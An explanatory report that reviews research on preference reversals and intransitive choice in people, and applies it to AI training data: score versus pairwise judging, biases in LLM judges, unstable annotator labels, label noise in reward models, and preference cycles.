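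- She takes the long shot over the cash and the cash over the safe bet. Her prices fit these choices, and she has a preference cycle.
- She takes the cash over both bets, so she overpriced the long shot.
- She takes both bets over the cash, so she underpriced the safe bet.
- She takes the safe bet over the cash and the cash over the long shot, so she made both pricing errors.

Overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two thirds of the reversals that could be classified. Cycles accounted for no more than 10 percent, and the rest involved underpricing of the safe bet. A similar reversal occurred between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later, with cycles accounting for about 15 percent of those cases.

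Li and Loomes (2022) object in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals* that this method left out many reversals. The cash sums were fixed in advance, so a reversal was usable only if the sum fell between the two prices. That excluded just under half of the reversals between bets and almost two thirds of those between delayed payments. The method also can't detect overpricing of the safe bet. If the safe bet is really worth only $3 to the woman, she will take $3.75 over it, just as her price of $3.50 implies.

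Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, avoided these problems by inferring each bet's value from repeated choices between the bet and various sums of cash. The value was the sum at which a person would choose the bet half the time. With these values, the reversals largely disappeared, although the same people showed the usual strong pattern when they named prices directly. They overpriced both kinds of bet, but the long shots by much more. This supports Tversky and colleagues' main conclusion, at least for bets.

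For delayed payments, Li and Loomes again found that people overpriced both options, but they also found substantial intransitivity in the choices themselves. They asked people to choose between £1,600 in a year and a half and £2,500 in five years, and to compare each with 11 sums of cash from £400 to £1,400. Each choice came up four times. Someone who took the cash in 12 of the 44 comparisons for one payment would value it at about £1,150.

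### Why the answer affects the weights

Tversky and colleagues attributed overpricing to scale compatibility, the tendency to give an attribute more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. The prize and the price are both in dollars, so the prize matters more in pricing than in choosing. Lichtenstein and Slovic had earlier suggested that people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not far enough. The long shot needs a much larger adjustment than the safe bet, so adjusting too little would inflate its price more. One student defended his price for a long shot by saying that it was less than half the prize, although his chance of winning was only 7 in 36.

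Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports the idea that people use the information differently when choosing than when pricing. Students chose the safe bet 73 percent of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, but only 34 percent of the time when it carried the smaller one. The difference in losses didn't affect their prices. The size of the long shot's prize relative to the safe bet's affected prices but not choices.

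If the units of the answer affect how people value a bet, asking them to state its value as a probability should reduce the prize's influence. *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (Collins and James, 2015) found fewer reversals with this method than with cash values.

In another effect, called prominence, people give extra weight to the most important attribute when they choose. In 1988, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road safety programs, one that would reduce annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million and one that would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. About two thirds of people chose the program that saved more lives. Others saw the same figures with one cost missing, and filled in the amount that would make the programs equally good. Nearly all of their answers implied a preference for the cheaper program. The choice isn't obviously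 the better guide here. People may choose to save more lives because that is easy to defend, without considering whether the money could save more lives elsewhere.

Changing weights may not be the whole explanation. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found results that didn't fit it, and proposed that people combine the same impressions differently when rating and pricing. Under some conditions, their participants seemed to add the appeal of the odds to the appeal of the prize when rating a bet, and to multiply the two when pricing it. Suppose the appeal of the odds and the prize is 0.95 and 0.25 for a safe bet, and 0.4 and 0.7 for a long shot. Adding ranks the safe bet higher (1.2 to 1.1), but multiplying ranks the long shot higher (0.28 to about 0.24). Ratings and prices can therefore disagree even though people rate and price each bet on its own.

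### Noise and response times

Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2016), in *Preference Reversals*, combine overpricing with random error. In their model, a person chooses the bet with the higher true value to her. The price she names for each bet is that value plus a random error, which is positive on average for long shots. The errors produce reversals in both directions, but because long shots are overpriced on average, it is much more common to choose the safer bet and put a higher price on the long shot.

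The model predicts that people will make choices that conflict with the prices more slowly than comparable choices that don't. This is because people choose slowly when the true values of two options are close, which is also when an error is more likely to reverse the order of their prices. In an experiment with 141 students, the prediction held for the usual reversal, but it held for the rarer opposite reversal under only one of two payment methods.

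A second experiment, with 215 students, removed the pricing task. Some students instead ranked six bets at a time by how much they wanted to play them. The usual reversal became rare, while choices that conflicted with the rankings were still slower. This is good evidence that naming a price causes most of the asymmetry. However, relative to how often students chose each bet, the opposite reversal was now more common than the usual one, whereas the model predicts equal rates.

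Random mistakes might explain that. Suppose someone truly prefers the safe bet in two thirds of pairs, and makes a mistake 10 percent of the time both when choosing and when ranking. Her ranking will contradict 14 percent of her safe choices but 25 percent of her long-shot choices, because a larger share of her long-shot choices are mistakes. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani (2020), in *Stochastic choice and preference reversals*, point out more generally that some apparent anomalies can arise without bias, from noisy choices, attitudes to risk and the experimenter's selection of bets. They still found a bias in selling prices, but only for long shots.

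### Judging options alone or side by side

People also usually see both options when they choose, but only one when they name a price. A student in the 1971 experiment said his assessment of a long shot changed when he saw it alone because "it wasn't being compared with something."

The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed in 1996 that seeing options together or separately can reverse people's preferences, even when the kind of answer stays the same. He asked people how much they would pay for two used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered an average of $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller one. Those who saw only one offered an average of $20 for the larger and $24 for the smaller. Everyone answered in dollars, so scale compatibility can't explain the reversal. Hsee argued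 that most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another dictionary, but can tell at once that a torn cover is bad.

Joint evaluation seems better here, because a dictionary's number of entries matters more than its cover. But seeing options together can draw attention to differences that don't matter, and a third option, such as a decoy, can distort the comparison.

### Scores and comparisons of AI answers

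Annotators evaluate AI answers separately when they score them one at a time, and jointly when they pick the better of two. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that preferences inferred from the two formats disagreed about 60 percent of the time, for both human and AI annotators. Human annotators tended to give higher scores to answers dense with information, but to favor accuracy when comparing two answers. Not all of the disagreements are outright reversals, because two answers can easily get the same score even though an annotator who has to compare them will pick one.

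*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested how irrelevant features affect AI judges when they compare two answers directly and when they score each one separately. The judges were four open models from the Llama and Qwen families. For each pair of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversations for testing chatbots, the researchers recorded which answer the judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing one to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering. The rewritten answer became the winner in about 35 percent of direct comparisons, but only 9 percent of the time when the judge scored each answer from 1 to 7. The gap was similar for all three features and all four judges.

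Some of these changed judgments may have been reasonable, because MT-Bench questions are open-ended and a rewrite can improve an answer. A second test avoids this problem by having the judges consider only whether an answer followed formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Both answers followed all of the instructions, and the judges gave them equal scores 85 to 93 percent of the time. When comparing the two answers, however, the judges declared a tie only 2 to 7 percent of the time, even though ties were allowed, and often favored the assertive or wordy version.

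Scoring therefore gave the right result when there was no relevant difference. But it could also miss small differences that matter, and Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that separate scores make subtle differences hard to detect. A judge that gave almost everything the same score would be very hard to distract, but it would miss most of these differences. Comparisons have their own problems, including preference cycles.

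### Judging one rule or many

AI judges can also reach different verdicts on the same rule depending on whether they check it alone or as part of a longer list. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, November 2026) gives an example in which a chatbot tells a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it checked 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, including that one.

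These verdicts contradict each other, because an answer that breaks one rule on a list can't comply with the whole list. In almost all the inconsistent cases, the judge was more lenient when given the full list. Inconsistency increased with the number of rules for every model tested. Prompting the judges to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but further training and clearer rules did.

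The contradiction doesn't show which verdict is right. A judge that checks one rule at a time may be too strict. If it wrongly reports a violation in 2 percent of checks, and its errors are independent, a harmless answer has a 68 percent chance of failing at least one of 57 rules. Liao and colleagues suspect training contributes to the problem, because developers typically reward models rule by rule and then expect them to follow all the rules at once.

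### Mixing formats in training data

When developers convert both scores and direct comparisons into pairs of chosen and rejected answers, the resulting ranking can depend on how many pairs come from each format. Suppose annotators pick a precise answer over a dense one in 70 percent of direct comparisons, but give the precise answer the higher score only 40 percent of the time, leaving out ties. If half of the pairs come from each format, the precise answer wins 55 percent of them. If three quarters come from scores, it wins only 47.5 percent, and a reward model trained on them will rank the dense answer first. Collecting more data in the same proportions only strengthens the statistical support for that ranking.

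It therefore makes sense to record the format of every judgment, keep ties, and have some annotators both score and compare the same answers. Developers can then estimate how much the format shifts the results before combining them, though this won't settle which format to trust. Scores seem better for deciding whether an answer meets a fixed standard, and comparisons for detecting small differences in quality, as long as annotators or judges aren't swayed by style.

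The choice of format also matters when testing the finished model. Bansal and colleagues found that models trained on comparisons did better than models trained on scores when evaluators compared answers, but not when they scored them. A developer who uses the same format for training and testing could easily miss this.

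## How stable are the judgments of people who label AI outputs?

A label is weak evidence of what an annotator prefers if she would give a different one next week. Most preference datasets can't be used to check for this, because annotators rarely see the same answers twice. Studies that repeat items report different rates of changed judgments, partly because they define a change differently.

### Repeating the same judgment

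*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) contains the most direct test. People compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, and one answer in each pair used stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons in which they had preferred one of the answers. They chose the same answer 68 percent of the time. The rate was 74 percent when they had originally called their choice much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better, though a gap of that size could be chance in such a small sample.

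Participants could also say the answers were about the same, and a switch to that option counted as a change, so the rate of full reversals was probably below 32 percent. If all the changes were reversals caused by random mistakes, Birnbaum's true-and-error formula would put the error rate at 20 percent per judgment, because 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. For comparison, people departed from their usual answer to the controversial kidney questions 12 to 14 percent of the time.

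*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found steadier judgments. Eight annotators rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, and each saw three pairs again at least 12 items later, with the left and right answers swapped. Across the 24 repeats, ratings of overall similarity changed by 0.33 points on average, and ratings of similarity in meaning by 0.21. No rating changed by more than one point. But the annotators were rating similarity rather than preference, and they may have remembered some pairs from earlier in the same session.

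People can also be consistent when they use a fine scale. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models and rate the answers on a slider from 1 to 100. In 44 cases, the same person rated identical answers to the same prompt, usually from closely related models. The two scores differed by a median of 1 point and an average of 5.8. When different people rated the same answer, their scores were 35 points apart on average. However, most of the identical answers appeared on the screen together, so the small differences mainly show how precisely people use a slider.

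### Similar prompts with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for larger contradictions in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100 (Li, Mire and colleagues, *PluriHarms*, 2026). They used a language model to score how similar two prompts were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. They then compared the same person's ratings of pairs that scored at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice. They counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. By this standard, 20 percent of the pairs of ratings in PRISM (136 of 683) and 36 percent in PluriHarms (240 of 673) were inconsistent.

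The PluriHarms figure is too high. All 673 pairs of ratings concern the same seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven differ in harmfulness. In 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, the annotator rated the more harmful prompt as more harmful, as the researchers expected. Their stricter count excludes these cases and uses a higher threshold for equivalent prompts. It finds 78 inconsistent cases, or 12 percent of the 673 pairs.

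For PRISM, they also report that the typical annotator was inconsistent on 56 percent of pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20 percent. One of their robustness checks gives a similar rate, 55 percent, but for a larger set of 43,933 pairs at the same threshold. That set seems to include different answers to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that PRISM's participants gave an average of 82 points to the answers they chose and 54 to the others.

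The three remaining pairs in PluriHarms are a better test, because Ghafouri and colleagues considered the two prompts in each pair equivalent. About 17 percent of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points within a pair. In one pair about misusing a nuclear reactor, one prompt asks how to override the boron controls and rapidly increase reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximize power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One annotator rated the first prompt 100 and the second 0.

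People could disagree about whether these two requests are the same. Increasing reactivity while ignoring alarms may sound like sabotage, while maximizing power may sound like recklessness. The average ratings were 80 and 65, so annotators as a group saw a difference. In another pair, about reverse-engineering an app for security research, 22 percent of ratings changed by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48 and 49. Increases and decreases nearly canceled out, which looks more like noise than an effect of wording.

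### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that unstable labels have different causes and need different treatment. They sorted 44 cases from PRISM in which one person scored the same model's identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart.

| Response | Meaning | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
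| Constructed preference | She forms a view from whatever is salient | 14 | Improve the question |
| Measurement artifact | She misreads the answer or the task | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | She has a real view, which may be unsettled | 1 | Train on it |

One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues called this a non-attitude because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain it. Another person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and 54, which they called a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. An answer that only repeated the user's question got 47 and 1, which suggests that the annotator hadn't read it properly the first time. The one genuine preference concerned an answer agreeing that nobody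 who leads an insurrection is a good person, which scored 63 and 85.

The distinctions make sense, but this exercise is weak evidence for them. Ghafouri and colleagues classed all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks. They treat this as support for the taxonomy, but they had classified the cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so the pattern largely follows from the method. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can produce the same scores. A better test would be whether the categories predict how people answer when they see the item again.

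The differing scores in the 44 cases may not come from separate occasions. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM showed two answers from the same model side by side, and these were sometimes identical. Several of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale, so some people may have rated one copy and left the other's slider untouched. The sample contains only cases with large score differences, so it can't show how common non-attitudes are among annotators' labels.

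### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of PluriHarms prompts. They measured inconsistency differently here. For each person and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / expected variance of equally many of her ratings picked at random.

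A low ratio means that an annotator rates prompts on the same theme alike. But Li and colleagues designed the prompts to range from harmless to dangerous, so an annotator who considers the details of each prompt can get a higher ratio than one who condemns everything about self-harm.

The half of annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. They may just be stricter, and the ratio doesn't show that their ratings are more genuine. Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different majority verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (about 11 percent), and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11 prompts. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7 percent, which is probably where the headline figure comes from.

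Even 11 percent may be higher than the figure for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues took 64 percent of their prompts from the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift in ratings can reverse a verdict.

### When someone switches the answer

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested annotators for choice blindness, the failure to notice when an experimenter reverses one's choice. Psychologists had earlier found it with photographs of faces and with moral opinions. Fifty people each made 20 comparisons between two AI answers. After four of these, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, presented it as their choice, and asked them to explain why they had selected it. They objected to 18 of the 200 switches, so 91 percent went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 people never objected.

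One participant chose an answer that explained why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. After the answers were switched, the participant praised the other one for its "specific and accurate information" about the brightest object in the sky, although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

A person who misses a switch may still have had a preference. Participants might have chosen the same answer again, but Wu never asked them to repeat a comparison. To notice the switch, they had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, with only one of them on the screen. In 69 of the 200 cases, their reasons matched the answer they had originally chosen, even though they were looking at the other one. Nine people who hadn't objected to any of their own switches described the switching in a questionnaire afterwards.

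The 42 cases in which people gave reasons that fit the switched answer are better evidence of weak preferences, though someone can name a strength of an answer she considers worse. Wu also cites experiments in which switching people's answers changed their later choices between faces and their voting intentions, which suggests that those preferences were not firmly settled. The 91 percent figure is not an error rate for preference labels, because annotation platforms don't normally switch people's answers.

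### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also trained two small reward models on a public Anthropic dataset after reversing some of the labels at random. For one model, the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16 percent of labels were wrong. For the other, it halved at about 33 percent. Accuracy on correctly labeled pairs changed much less. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30 percent.

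Under the Bradley-Terry model, random labeling mistakes make a reward model less confident well before they make it choose the wrong answer. Suppose 80 percent of annotators prefer x to y, and someone reverses 30 percent of the labels at random. Then x still wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 percent of the time, although its score advantage over y falls from 1.39 to 0.49.

Mistakes on close comparisons had a larger effect. When Wu reversed the 30 percent of labels with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model changed its verdict on 40 percent of test pairs, compared with 20 percent when the same number of labels were reversed at random. Reversing every close label is harsher than ordinary instability, because an annotator with no preference would reverse only about half of them.

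Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. When half of the labels were reversed, the model's picks were no better than random, as one would expect from labels that carry no information. But the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen no problem.

### Position, previous items and fatigue

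An answer's place on the screen can affect whether people choose it. Wu describes an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason. The previous item can also affect the next judgment, so a mediocre answer may look good after a terrible one. Tired annotators may read less carefully and rely on easy cues such as length.

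Qiu and colleagues' repeated items give a rough idea of the combined effect of these influences. Each repeat came later in the session, usually after a different item, and with the sides reversed, but no similarity rating moved by more than one point out of five. The effects could be larger for preferences, because a habit of favoring the left-hand answer affects which answer wins but not how similar the two look.

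Randomizing which answer appears on the left keeps position from favoring either answer on average, but it doesn't remove the effect from individual labels. Suppose people prefer x to y 80 percent of the time when they read both answers, but in a fifth of comparisons pick the left-hand one without reading. With random sides, x wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74 percent of the time. This has the same effect as reversing 10 percent of the labels at random.

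Randomizing the order of answers prevents any one answer from always following a terrible one or always coming last, but each rating still depends partly on what came before. It also can't remove a bias toward some feature of the answers. If tired annotators favor long answers, those answers get higher ratings wherever they appear.

AI judges can also have position bias, but it is easier to check because a developer can show the judge two answers in both orders without it remembering its first verdict. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes tests that average an AI judge's scores over both orders. As with people, this balances out the effect of position but not a shared preference for long or confident answers.

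Group averages can be very stable even when individual labels are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's preferences between ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers, with the order randomized. It repeatedly split the data into random halves and found that the preferences in the two halves had a reliability of about 0.97, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This shows that individual errors mostly cancel out, but a bias shared by most annotators would appear in both halves and would not lower the reliability.

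## How common are preference cycles in AI training data, and what causes them?

In the tests so far, AI judges gave cyclic verdicts on roughly 5 to 15 percent of triples of answers. The rate for human labels is harder to estimate. People's votes often form cycles between AI models, but some margins are small enough to be due to chance, and most preference datasets are structured so that no cycle could appear.

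### Which datasets could show a cycle

A cycle requires at least three answers to the same prompt and a separate judgment on each of the three pairs. Entries in preference datasets usually have only two answers, so they can't contain a cycle. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes several widely used datasets, few of which meet both conditions. RewardBench, a test set for reward models, has 2,985 entries with one pair each. RM-Bench has six answers per prompt but compares only the three good ones with the three bad ones, so any three answers include a pair without a label.

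MT-Bench is more useful. It has six answers to each of 160 prompts, and people voted on 1,814 of the 2,400 possible pairs. But those pairs received only 3,355 votes, an average of fewer than two each, and different people cast them. Nectar has seven answers to each of 183,000 prompts. GPT-4 compared all 21 pairs for each prompt and then sorted the answers into a ranking, which removed any cycles in the comparisons.

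Labels that come from scores can't form cycles either. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) compiles 1.3 million preferences between long answers to questions. Its largest source is a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange comments, in which a comment counts as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher score. If A outscored B and B outscored C, then A outscored C, so these labels would contain no cycles even if every voter had cyclic preferences.

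### How many cycles noise produces

Where a dataset does allow the test, some cycles will appear by chance. Coin flips make a quarter of triples cyclic, as noted earlier, and even a judge with a perfectly transitive set of scores produces some. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley-Terry model and chooses x over y 70 percent of the time, and y over z 70 percent of the time. The odds are 7 to 3 in both cases, so for x against z they are 49 to 9, or 84.5 percent. The two possible cycles then have these probabilities:

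x over y, y over z, z over x: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.155 = 0.076

y over x, z over y, x over z: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.845 = 0.076

Together they make up about 15 percent of triples. The share falls quickly as the judge becomes more decisive:

| x over y, and y over z | x over z | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 69% | 22% |
| 70% | 84.5% | 15% |
| 80% | 94% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 99% | 2% |

Human annotators probably don't belong at the low-error end of this table. The ten people who repeated their comparisons of ChatGPT answers after three days changed enough of their choices to imply an error rate of up to 20 percent. Someone with a fixed ranking who makes independent mistakes 20 percent of the time will produce a cycle in 16 percent of triples. Finding cycles in 15 percent of the triples in a set of human labels would therefore not, by itself, be evidence that anyone's preferences were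 cyclic.

### AI judges

Jahan and colleagues asked three AI models to choose between answers and found cycle rates of 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5. These models are no longer current, so newer judges may produce fewer cycles. Going by the table, a Bradley-Terry judge would produce the same rates if it chose the better of two neighboring answers about 84, 74 and 70 percent of the time, respectively.

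This comparison is rough for two reasons. First, Jahan and colleagues call a triple untestable if the same answer wins the first two comparisons, because the third then can't complete a cycle. If their rates exclude such triples, coin flips would give a cycle rate of at least a third, not a quarter. Second, they ran the judges at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, and took the majority of three runs. The judges would probably repeat most of their cycles if run this way again, so the cycles are not random noise in the usual sense.

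Even a repeatable cycle can have a trivial cause, such as a judge that can't tell three answers apart and always picks the one it sees first. It will choose A over B, B over C and C over A if the first-named answer in each pair is shown first. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, accuracy fell by 2.0 percentage points for Gemini-2.5 and 1.7 for Llama-4, and rose by 0.5 for GPT-4o. The judges with more cycles were also more sensitive to position, but three models are too few to establish a link.

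Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four tasks. The models chose the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. To control for order and wording, they presented each pair in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

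They then measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, which the Bradley-Terry model always satisfies. For comparison, they simulated a chooser with one score per item, whose choice probabilities depended only on the gap between scores. The real choices fell further short than the simulated ones in nearly every case, even with the order and wording held fixed, and the typical excess was between 1 and 9 percentage points. Some of the violations were full cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

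Chawla and colleagues conclude that the models' choices come from a mixture of rankings. In most cases, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted choices on new pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. But their test only rules out a single ranking with the same kind of noise for every pair. If some pairs are harder to compare than others, choices based on one ranking can also violate strong stochastic transitivity. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate correlated noise from a mixture.

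The mixtures don't always represent different values, either. In the city task, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver 41st out of 50 in its main ranking, but third in two others with a combined weight of 41 percent. This looks like confusion about a fact. A developer who used such a model to label data would get contradictory labels that don't reflect any disagreement among people.

### Human votes

Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, examined seven sets of votes on the outputs of AI models, including five from the comparison site Chatbot Arena. In all seven, one model (the Condorcet winner) beat each of the others in a majority of votes. But four of the seven had a majority cycle among the other models. None satisfied strong stochastic transitivity, so the Bradley-Terry model can't exactly reproduce the win rates in any of them.

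Some of these cycles rest on very small margins. Among eight image generators, the winner took 60 to 74 percent of the votes against each rival. Lower in the ranking, model B beat D with 52 percent, D beat C with 52 percent, and C beat B with 51 percent. Distinguishing 51 percent from an even split at the usual significance level takes about 9,600 votes on a single pair. B, C, D and a fourth model were all within two points of even against each other. If people had no preference among four models, the observed majorities would still contain at least one cycle 62.5 percent of the time.

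In the votes on chatbots, GPT-4 beat every other model, and the cycle was among three small models, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-Snoozy. Gharat and colleagues required only one comparison between each pair of models in this dataset, so some win rates may come from only a few votes.

Models can also form a cycle when the answers to each prompt do not, because the votes cover many prompts. Suppose a third of prompts are about coding, a third about history and a third about cooking. If everyone ranks the models X, Y, Z on coding, Y, Z, X on history and Z, X, Y on cooking, the overall win rates form a cycle even though everyone agrees on the ranking for each prompt. A reward model could represent these preferences perfectly because it scores answers to one prompt at a time, but a leaderboard with one score per model could not.

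### How people with consistent preferences form a cycle together

When people disagree about the answers to a single prompt, a reward model can't avoid the problem in this way. Suppose a user asks whether to refinance a mortgage, and three groups of annotators compare a short answer, a detailed one and a cautious one that recommends seeing an adviser:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
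| 1 | Short | Detailed | Cautious |
| 2 | Detailed | Cautious | Short |
| 3 | Cautious | Short | Detailed |

If the groups are equally large, two thirds of annotators prefer short answers to detailed ones, two thirds prefer detailed to cautious, and two thirds prefer cautious to short. This is a Condorcet cycle. More labels won't remove it, because a majority really does hold each of these preferences.

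The groups don't have to be the same size. With 45, 35 and 20 percent of annotators, the three majorities are 65, 80 and 55 percent, and the cycle remains. It disappears only when one group reaches half. But real annotators may also hold any of the other three possible rankings, which tend to break the cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, simulated populations with all six rankings in random proportions and found a cycle in about 6 percent of them. A cycle among any particular three answers is therefore fairly unlikely unless the disagreement has the right pattern.

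Some evidence suggests that human data contain distinct rankings. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture model to people's votes on the self-driving car dilemmas. The model gave a weight of 59 percent to a ranking that favored saving children and pregnant women, 26 percent to one that favored saving doctors, executives and other high-status people who obeyed the law, and 15 percent to a third. These weights are shares of choices rather than identified groups of people, so the same person could have contributed to more than one ranking. They also don't show whether the majority preferences form a cycle.

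### Does a cycle become certain as answers are added?

Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, a reward model can agree with the majority on every pair of answers if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Checking triples is enough, because three of the answers in any longer cycle always form a cycle themselves. For example, suppose the majority prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If it also prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle; otherwise, A, C and D do.

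Their main theorem on cycles concerns a panel of at least three annotators who each rank n answers. The probability that the majority preferences contain at least one cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it approaches certainty exponentially fast as n grows. In the simplest version, annotators draw their rankings independently and every ranking is equally likely. In the more general version, each answer has a strength, and annotators build their rankings by repeated choices under Luce's rule.

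The probability of a majority cycle grows with the number of answers. If three annotators rank three answers at random, 12 of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations produce a majority cycle, or one in 18. A set of n answers can be split into n/3 separate triples. Random rankings of separate triples are independent, so the chance that none of them is cyclic is (17/18)^(n/3). The chance of at least one cycle is therefore at least about 44 percent with 30 answers and about 99.7 percent with 300. The true probabilities are higher because the calculation leaves out overlapping triples.

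The near certainty of some cycle among 300 answers is less alarming for reward models than it sounds, because few triples are cyclic. Any particular triple has a one in 18 chance of being cyclic, however many answers there are, so about 94 percent of triples have a consistent majority ranking.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will very probably fail to capture human preferences. That seems too strong, because their cycles come from the small size of the panel. Under Luce's rule, the chance that an annotator ranks x above y follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so a Bradley-Terry reward model would describe the population perfectly. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, for example, a panel of three annotators produces a majority cycle 2.5 percent of the time, even though the population they come from has no cycle. If all the strengths are equal, the population is evenly split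 on every pair, so there is no majority preference to misrepresent.

Unlike the annotators in the theorem, real annotators seldom rank every answer to a prompt, and many preference datasets have one or two votes per pair from different people. The theorem also limits how much stronger one answer can be than another, so close contests become inevitable as answers are added. That limit is plausible for hundreds of answers from the same model, but less so for a mixture of good answers and nonsense.

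The largest difference is that Luce's rule assumes that all annotators draw from the same distribution. It leaves out lasting disagreements, like the one about the mortgage answers, which can produce a cycle no matter how many people vote. The theorem assumes a particular pattern of disagreement, so whether cycles in real data would persist with a larger panel depends on how annotators actually disagree.

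### Cycles that researchers build

Some experiments avoid the shortage of suitable data by constructing cycles. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, started from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rates answers on four criteria, and used a different criterion for each pair. These are the ratings of three answers to a question about an arts center in Mississippi:

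| Answer | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

A beats B on honesty, B beats C on truthfulness, and C beats A on helpfulness, but nobody has to hold all three preferences at once. Someone who added up the ratings would rank C first with 17 points, then A with 14 and B with 13.

Zhang and colleagues present this example as a cycle that can occur without a change of criteria. They say some evaluators would prefer B to C because B discusses the right institution, while others would prefer C to A because C is thorough. That explanation involves different people with different priorities, who could produce a Condorcet cycle if the groups were the right sizes. The ratings contain no information about those sizes.

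Constructed data can show whether a model can represent cycles. On Zhang and colleagues' four cyclic datasets, a Bradley-Terry reward model predicted 50 to 63 percent of comparisons correctly, while a model that allows cycles predicted all of them correctly. No set of scores can match more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so the Bradley-Terry model could not have exceeded 67 percent.

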